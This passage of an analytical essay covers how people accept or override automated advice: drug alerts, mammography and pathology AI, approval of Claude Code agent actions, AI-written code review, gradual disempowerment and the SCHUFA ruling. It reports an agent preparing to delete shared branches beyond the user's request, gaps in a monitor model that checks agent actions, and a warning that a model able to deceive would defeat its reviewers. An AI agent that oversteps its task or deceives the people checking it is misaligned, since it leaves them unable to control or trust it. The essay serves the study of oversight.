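In two of the studies behind this table, set in intensive-care units in 2016 and 2017, clinicians overrode about 87 per cent of interaction alerts in one and 92 per cent in the other. Evaluators judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82 per cent appropriate in the second. The difference may come from the alerts, the patients or the evaluators' criteria. The review could not establish what criteria were used in the study that found no appropriate overrides. Disagreement between individual evaluators is an unlikely explanation, because those within a study usually agreed.

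*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, allows a rough estimate of mistaken departures. Its software produced 24,849 interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011, and doctors accepted 40 per cent of them. Reviewers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. For every 100 alerts, that gives 40 accepted, 41 overridden for good reason and 19 overridden wrongly. If all 40 accepted alerts were useful, then

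mistaken departures = 19 ÷ (40 + 19) ≈ 32 per cent

The share is higher if some of the accepted alerts were unnecessary, because there were then fewer useful ones. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure may be too high for other clinicians. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

### Alert fatigue

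Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings, right ones included, because most of them are useless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can turn overriding into an automatic habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The volume makes this plausible. One large health system's inpatient software interrupted clinicians 53,106 times a month, according to research cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. Dealing with the alerts took about 71 hours a month in total:

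71 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 53,106 alerts ≈ 4.8 seconds each

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, although many studies use it as a proxy. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how it measured fatigue, which was by counting alerts. They argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would override every type of alert at a similarly high rate. In one study they discuss, overrides of interaction alerts were the most likely to be wrong, although clinicians overrode other types more often. This suggests that clinicians underestimated interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts explained the danger poorly. Showing fewer alerts would not solve that problem. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established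 baseline, which requires data over time.

A trial of cameras in two South Australian aged-care homes came close to showing such a decline. It ran at Northgate House and Mount Pleasant from March 2021 to March 2022, according to SA Health, the state's health department. Software analysed video and sound for falls, screams and calls for help, and alerted staff. The homes had expected up to 10 false alerts a day but received about three times as many, more than 12,000 over the year, according to an evaluation by the consultancy PwC reported in iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Staff crouching to help a resident triggered many of them. According to Crikey (2022), staff reported alert fatigue and were overwhelmed by responding to false alarms.

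By the final months staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least once they did not respond to a real fall. The 12,000 false alarms are the total for the year, not just for the period before that fall. In its answer in the Parliament of South Australia (2022), the state government described them as alerts "not verified as 'true events'", which is slightly weaker than calling them false. Staff may not have verified the alerts they didn't answer, so a few of the 12,000 could have been real events.

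These accounts do not show whether staff left the fall unanswered because they had stopped trusting the alerts or because they had run out of time, and the two problems would need different remedies. The harm from the missed alert is also hard to judge, because without the cameras staff would have had no alert at all. The system would have made them less able to respond only if they had come to depend on it or if false alarms had taken them away from residents. The state's health minister, Chris Picton, said that responding to false reports had taken up staff time, according to SEN News' *Vivotek Rejects False Alarms Claims*. PwC could not tell whether the technology had made care better or worse. The state did not keep the system running after the evaluation.

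### How the design of an alert changes the override rate

A hospital can change its override rate with the same doctors. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* measured how often software stopped questionable prescriptions at each of three alert levels in one specialist hospital.

| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
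|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| All | 123,914 | 40,877 | 33.0% |

The hospital's overall departure rate, 67 per cent, does not describe any of the three levels. It would fall if the hospital turned off the reminders, even if doctors took warnings no more seriously than before.

Doctors rarely depart from mandatory alerts, partly because a rule requires them to comply, as it did for Australia's aged-care assessors. These alerts can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by accident.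 The researchers ended the trial early.

Overrides also tend to come from a few bad alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that eleven of the 1,500 interruptive alerts at one institution accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Clinicians overrode those eleven about 95 per cent of the time and the rest about 75 per cent. Repairing or removing the eleven would spare clinicians many interruptions, but the override rate for the other alerts would still be high.

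Doctors accept alerts more often when they are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. The rate was 14 per cent for inpatients and 52 per cent in family and internal medicine. It was 30 per cent for the slowest metabolisers, who were at greatest risk, and 39 per cent for the intermediate group.

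Alerts that doctors mostly override can still be worth having, if the few they accept prevent enough harm. Bell and colleagues found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing after alerts were introduced. But most of the studies had weak designs, and randomised trials reported a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies that compared prescribing before and after or over time (50 of 56). Few studies measured whether patients did better.

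### Wrong ratings in mammography

With diagnostic software, the danger is usually the reverse, that doctors accept advice they should reject. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues, tested this in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the product did not exist and the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

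Readers rated a much smaller share of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong (catch rate) | Mistaken departures | Departure rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 20% |
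| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 24% |

The catch rate of the very experienced readers was more than twice that of the inexperienced ones, but their departure rate was only about four points higher. The reason is that 38 of the 50 suggestions were right, so mistaken departures make up most of the departure rate, and these were similar in all three groups. A manager who saw only the departure rates would hardly notice the difference in skill. (The rates are minimums because a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong category also departed.)

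Inexperienced readers were also more likely than experienced ones to follow a false suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives their average degree of bias as 4, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Such an error can send a healthy woman for further tests.

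The 60-point drop for inexperienced readers overstates the damage that wrong advice does, because it compares wrong advice with right advice, which probably raised their accuracy above what they would have achieved alone. Measuring the damage would require the same readers' ratings without any suggestion.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The mammography study could measure a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that participants corrected, because the researchers had planted the errors. They took cases whose correct answer was already known, replaced some of the software's outputs with wrong ones, and did not tell participants which outputs were wrong.

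A hospital can rarely do this with its ordinary records. It learns that advice was wrong only if a biopsy, a second reader or the patient's later illness reveals the error, and errors that everyone accepted are the least likely to be discovered.

Planting errors also lets a study use fewer cases. If a tool were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a reader would have to work through about 600 images to see 12 errors. The mammography study needed 50. Researchers can also plant errors in easy cases. Real tools tend to fail on difficult cases, which the doctor might have misjudged anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the advice caused the mistake.

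Planting errors this often makes the test less realistic. A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and readers who notice several errors may become more watchful than they would be at work, which would raise the catch rate. A long run of correct advice in a real clinic could make them less watchful and lower it. Planted errors may also be cruder or subtler than real ones. Twelve errors per reader are too few to grade an individual, since catching one more would change that reader's rate by about eight percentage points.

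Another simulated study compared the performance of 223 health professionals at baseline with their performance when given correct and incorrect AI support. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. The factor of ten is probably a ratio of odds, because a probability above 10 per cent cannot grow tenfold. For a professional who would be right half the time alone, a tenfold increase in odds, from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, would raise accuracy to about 91 per cent.

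### Pathologists and an AI with its own errors

*Stuck on Suggestions* instead used a working AI that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, with the AI's estimate and an explanation of it on screen. They did half of the images in each round against a 10-second countdown.

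The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist puts a sample above that line when it is really below it, the genetic test may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant moved to the AI's side of the line after having been on the other side two weeks earlier. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected an error. The other 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one:

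38 ÷ 560 ≈ 7 per cent

Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates from 6 to 11 per cent.

The 560 cases include all those in which the AI was right or the participant's first answer was already wrong, so this figure is not a catch rate. A catch rate would count only the cases in which a participant was right at first and then got wrong advice from the AI. If there were 190 of those cases, participants gave way in 20 per cent of them. If there were 76, they gave way in half.

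The time limit did not change how often judgements were overturned, with 19 out of 280 in each condition. But the overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also relied slightly more on the AI's figure under the countdown. With only 19 cases in each condition, the comparison of error sizes is tentative. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown differs from the pressure of a full tray of slides.

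Some of the 38 changes may have nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary considerably, and a pathologist who looks at a borderline image twice may put it on different sides of the cutoff without any advice. A control group that repeated the task unaided would show how often this happens.

The AI still made the participants more accurate on average. Without the countdown, their estimates were 13.6 points from the truth when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. With the countdown, the distance fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Both results can hold because moving an estimate from 60 towards a true value of 45 reduces the average error without crossing the 25 per cent line that matters for treatment. A hospital that measured only the average error would therefore miss the judgements that the AI had moved to the wrong side of that line.

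### Accurate advice that doctors underused

Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a large language model as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score for diagnostic reasoning of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

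Judged by the share of the possible improvement, the doctors got about an eighth of what the software could have added:

2 ÷ 16 = 12.5 per cent

The result is evidence that the doctors underused the model, but not necessarily that they rejected its advice. They could choose what to ask it, if anything, so some may never have seen the right answer. The written cases also suit a model because someone had already gathered the relevant facts, which takes up much of a real consultation. The trial scored each doctor's reasoning as a whole, so it gives neither a catch rate nor a rate of mistaken departures.

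Later trials are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises a trial in which the same kind of assistance modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained in AI or the tool is part of a shared workflow. The paper's own experiment, which gave doctors spoken suggestions during simulated consultations, found a sign of overreliance. Making the advice harder to ignore may therefore increase both the benefits and the errors it causes.

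Underuse and overuse can come from the same habit. Researchers measure how far advice moves a person with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's estimate had a weight of about 0.44 in the final estimate, nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate. Studies of advice from other people usually find a weight of about 0.3.

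Whether 0.44 is too much or too little depends on how good the AI is. If the errors of the doctor and the AI are independent and neither errs consistently in one direction, the best weight for the AI is

best weight = doctor's error² ÷ (doctor's error² + AI's error²)

where "error" means the typical size of a mistake. Suppose the doctor is typically 15 points out. If the AI is also 15 points out, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI is only 5 points out, it is 225 ÷ 250, or 0.9. If the AI is 30 points out, it is 225 ÷ 1,125, or 0.2. A doctor who always splits the difference underuses the accurate AI and overuses the poor one. The formula is a simplification, because a blurred image can mislead both, but it shows that doctors need to know how reliable a tool is on the case in front of them. The pathology study found that participants did rely less on the AI's worse estimates, though not enough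 to ignore them.

### Evidence from working clinics

Hospital software logs millions of responses to drug alerts. Comparable counts for diagnostic AI in everyday use are hard to find. A finished report may contain only the doctor's conclusion, without the software's suggestion or what the doctor thought before seeing it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers indirect evidence from a randomised trial with real patients. Some specialists received material from PreA, a chatbot that prepared the consultation. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of doctors who had not received it. The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. The researchers conclude that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text.

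The similarity of the notes is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it does not show how often doctors departed from the chatbot's suggestions. The notes could be similar because the doctors read the material critically, because they ignored it, or because the chatbot usually proposed what they would have done anyway. To distinguish these explanations, the trial would need to compare each of the chatbot's suggestions with the final decision.

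### Why doctors dismiss some advice and follow other advice

Timing probably explains part of the contrast. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided, while the suggested BI-RADS category was on the screen as the radiologist formed an opinion. In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60 per cent) when the patient had taken such drugs before. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 37 overrides of 949 alerts (about 4 per cent) for everyone else. Clinicians may have been sticking to an earlier decision, or they may have sensibly treated the earlier prescription as evidence that the patient could tolerate the drug. The figures do not show which.

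Doctors also judge software by their past experience with it. If nine alerts in ten have been useless, a doctor has good reason to expect the next one to be useless as well. The mammography readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Both groups drew a reasonable conclusion from past cases and applied it to an exception. More experience with a tool will not help them unless something signals that the case is different. Showing how confident the software is might provide that signal, as the mammography researchers suggest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports, however, that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

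In all three settings, doctors often took the course that required the least effort. Dismissing a drug alert takes a click, whereas accepting it means finding another drug. Copying a suggested rating takes no work, whereas rejecting it requires a careful reading of the image. A doctor with access to a language model saves effort by not consulting it. Deference also increases as advice becomes harder to verify, according to the same review. However, these studies differ in many other ways, and none varied effort alone.

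Liability could push doctors either to follow advice or to check it. A doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right leaves a record of having been warned, but a doctor who follows advice is still responsible for the diagnosis. If Albright is right that Kentucky's judges followed a recommendation partly because it let them share the blame, doctors may do the same. Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. His experiment did not test this, but a new one could plant the same errors in the advice given to two groups of radiologists and tell only one group that they would have to justify their ratings to a colleague.

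## People approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send messages. Usually, the agent proposes an action and the person must click to approve it before it happens, so the person formally decides every step. A radiologist gets one suggestion for each image, but a programmer who works with an agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

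Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, at first asked by default for approval of every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Such requests can be hard to judge. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated Anthropic engineering post, describes an incident from an internal log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (unfinished lines of work in the code). The agent prepared a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A command like that is easy to approve because it looks like a sensible way to do the job.

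### Approval rates and experience

According to the engineering post, users approve 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, gives 97 per cent, a departure rate of 3 per cent. Anthropic does not explain the difference or give the number of requests behind either figure.

Both rates cover only the requests that reached a person. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, so nobody approved or refused anything in them and they do not affect either rate.

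Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, shows how people's habits change with experience. In the paper, a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic infers that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, reporting that these users don't intervene much more often. The counts are consistent with both views. A user who approves actions by hand can object by refusing a request, which is not counted as an interruption, so part of the rise in interruptions may be the same objections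 in another form. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32 per cent of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. If the 32 per cent holds for experienced users, they interrupt for the first of these reasons in about 3 turns out of 100.

### Why careful users also approve nearly everything

Most commands that a programming agent proposes are harmless, such as listing files or running a test, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users refuse 3 per cent of the harmless ones because they want the job done differently. A careful user who catches every dangerous request and an inattentive one who catches a tenth of them would refuse

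careful: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.03 ≈ 3.1 per cent

inattentive: 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.03 ≈ 3.0 per cent

The careful user refuses about 31 requests in 1,000 and the inattentive one about 30. No approval rate could reveal the difference.

Other data could show how carefully users review the commands they approve. Response times would show whether users had time to read a command. Comparing refusal rates for risky and routine requests would show whether users refuse the risky ones more often. If refusals became rarer over a long session while the mix of commands stayed the same, fatigue would be the likely reason. Anthropic's August post does not give response times, but it reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. The same people therefore do push back when they are asked to approve a plan rather than a single command. However, a user who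 rejects a plan may only be asking for a different one, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users catch errors.

### One dangerous command in a long session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, as in the mammography experiment, planted an error. Partway through each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The four inner figures below are calculated from the published totals.

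| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the planted dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

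The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably lowered their catch rate. They also knew they were being evaluated, which probably raised it. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands they refused. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

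Its figures from real use are weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, perhaps according to the task, and a model did the grading. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

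On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. In those sessions a person no longer decides every step, so what matters is how many dangerous actions the second model catches. Anthropic had reported in its earlier engineering post that this model missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions (17 per cent). It also wrote there that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the change to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

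### Judging a model that is right three times in four

A reviewer who refuses more often is not necessarily a better one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 participants each received four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, questioned the model, and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

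Participants got 55 per cent right alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. The published figures also allow an estimate of what the departures did:

- The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of these right, a catch rate of 37.5 per cent.
- Participants got about 545 questions right in all, so about 473 of these were among the 576 on which the model was right. They spoiled the other 103 or so.
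- They therefore departed from the model's answer on about 175 questions, or 23 per cent, and ended up with 31 fewer right answers than if they had always accepted it.

Even the catch rate overstates how well participants caught the model's errors on their own. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the participant was following it. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand made participants more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall.

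The second study allowed much more checking. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. That half got 73 per cent right and the others got 74 per cent, so again neither group did better than the model, which got 75 per cent. After doing their research, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

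The participants were lay people judging 2023 models on specialist questions, whereas a programmer approving a command usually knows the subject better. In other respects, the participants' task was easy. Many who caught an error did so by getting the model to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this would fail against a model that could deceive competently.

### More code, with less human review

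People also approve changes later, when a programmer submits finished work as a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

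| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. About 65 of these received a human review with a comment, up from 39, and about 99 received no human review, up from 11. (The review shares used for these counts may start from a slightly different month than the volume.) Reviewers as a group therefore did more careful work than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

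Reverts, which undo a merged change, did not rise as a share of pull requests. After merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature. Less review may have done no harm, either because the AI's code was good, the automated reviewers caught what mattered, or the old reviews had caught little. The comparison of individual pull requests partly supports this. With author, month and size held constant, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review, and since the mandate they had received about 9 per cent more human comments.

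The other reading is that the company lost its means of noticing harm. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the review behind it has changed. Faults must be found before they can be reverted, and a team that reads less code may find fewer of them. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, measured at the level of AI use in April 2026. Without records linking each fix to the code it repaired, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage. Both readings fit their data. To choose between them, the company would have to trace faults and outages back to the changes that caused them, and compare changes that a person had reviewed with those that nobody had.

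The study describes the merge rate as "essentially flat", yet the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. That share is the closest thing in the study to a departure rate, and its rise suggests more refusals, though some of the increase may come from authors abandoning drafts that took little effort to produce.

The evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones. But it also found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments, which doesn't look like simple inattention.

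### How control could pass without a decision to hand it over

Some researchers see these habits as a small example of a larger danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the main statement of this view. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over more of the work. People could then lose influence, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys an order.

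Their subject is society as a whole. In a single team that approves an agent's work, the argument would need four things to happen:

- The agent's proposals become so good that approving them is nearly always right.
- People check less, because checking seldom finds anything.
- Their ability to check declines, and newcomers never acquire it.
- The organisation comes to depend on the agent's speed, so that refusing holds up everyone's work.

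The team would then still have the right to refuse, but the outcome would follow the agent's proposals. In the terms used for welfare offices and courts, the advice would be decisive in practice.

There is some evidence that people check less and that their ability to check declines. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught fewer dangerous commands than those early in a session. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to read and debug code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account, but a loss of control would matter most at companies like his, which use AI to build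 the next AI. In 2024, an international group of scientists asked that no AI be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding cannot satisfy that demand.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a right to refuse can be effective even if people seldom use it. A train's emergency brake gives passengers some control even on journeys when nobody pulls it. Anthropic takes a similar view of agents, that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, go further. Drawing on work by Baum and Laux, they distinguish a person whose approval a process needs to continue from one who stands outside the process and can correct it. They count only the second as an overseer, and write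 that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". On this view, removing most approval clicks could improve oversight if people used the time to watch for real trouble. Auto mode works partly like this, returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The power to stop an AI agent is useful only if someone notices the danger, and watching for it is tedious. Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. A better interface made the work more stimulating but left them unsure whether their feedback had any effect. Overseers also need grounds for refusing. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it. For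 example, an agent that asks to delete a folder could add that it would keep the folder if any program still used it, and the user could check whether any does.

The other reply is that relying on reliable advice is not a loss of control. Programmers do not read the machine code their compilers produce, and nobody thinks that compilers have taken control. Recchia's participants would have scored higher by accepting every answer. This reply is strong when people know how reliable a tool is from something other than their own approvals, and when they can undo its mistakes. Anthropic estimated, using its own model, that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its programming interface appeared irreversible. The reply is weaker if a system behaves well on ordinary tasks but badly on rare, important ones, because its record on the ordinary tasks is then little evidence of how it will behave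 on the others.

### Facts that would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be how often experienced staff catch serious errors in their own projects, measured repeatedly over months. A low but stable rate would suggest that the checks were never very effective, while a falling rate would support Kulveit's side.

The argument also depends on whether people can still judge the work without help. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. Those people would have to know the design and behaviour of what they had built, but not why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it.

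The last fact is what it would cost to start refusing again. He's company could estimate it. To bring human review back from 68 to 89 per cent of pull requests at the current volume, reviewers would have to look at about 31 per cent more of them:

89 ÷ 68 ≈ 1.31

To restore the old share of reviews with a written comment, they would need about 86 per cent more of those:

39 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.86

Each reviewer already handles twice as many pull requests as before, so the company would have to hire more reviewers, merge less code, or both. That would be expensive but possible if it could still find people able to read the code.

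## SCHUFA: when a court treats advice as the decision

A software company may choose how many people read its code, but organisations that use software to judge people have less freedom in the European Union. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

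An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and contains safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must also tell the person about the logic involved. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

Read literally, the word "solely" would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. European regulators narrowed this loophole in guidelines last revised in 2018. As the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains, the human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This addresses a token reviewer inside one organisation, but not a case in which one company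 computes the advice and another makes the decision.

### The score and the refused loan

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

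The lender was not a party to the case, but it could have said, just as conveniently, that it had made its own decision and did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether the score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, answered on 7 December 2023 that it can be. Article 22 has three conditions, and the judges found that the score met all of them:

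- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **It must be solely automated.** Nobody disputed that producing the score was automated profiling.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

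Producing a score is therefore a decision in its own right where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges looked for automation at the agency, where no person sets the score, and for the score's effect at the bank. Article 22 therefore applies to SCHUFA if refusals follow low scores, even when a bank employee signs every refusal. This is close to a test of whether the advice decides the outcome in practice.

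The judges' main practical reason was that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would generally be unable to give one, because it does not know how the score works.

One objection is that the agency's legal duties now depend on what its clients do. The same score counts as a decision when it goes to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only as information when it goes to a lender that treats it as one factor among ten. The agency may not know how a client uses its scores.

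The judgment does not ban credit scoring, because one of the exceptions may apply. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law authorises such scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score, not its production.

### What a claimant has to prove

The outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. The judgment gives no figure for "almost all", and another agency could dispute the finding. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling more widely, as a description of banks that follow the scores in almost all their credit decisions. The judges referred only to insufficient scores, and the difference matters when someone tries to measure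 it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender handles 1,000 applications:

| Score | Applications | Refused | Granted |
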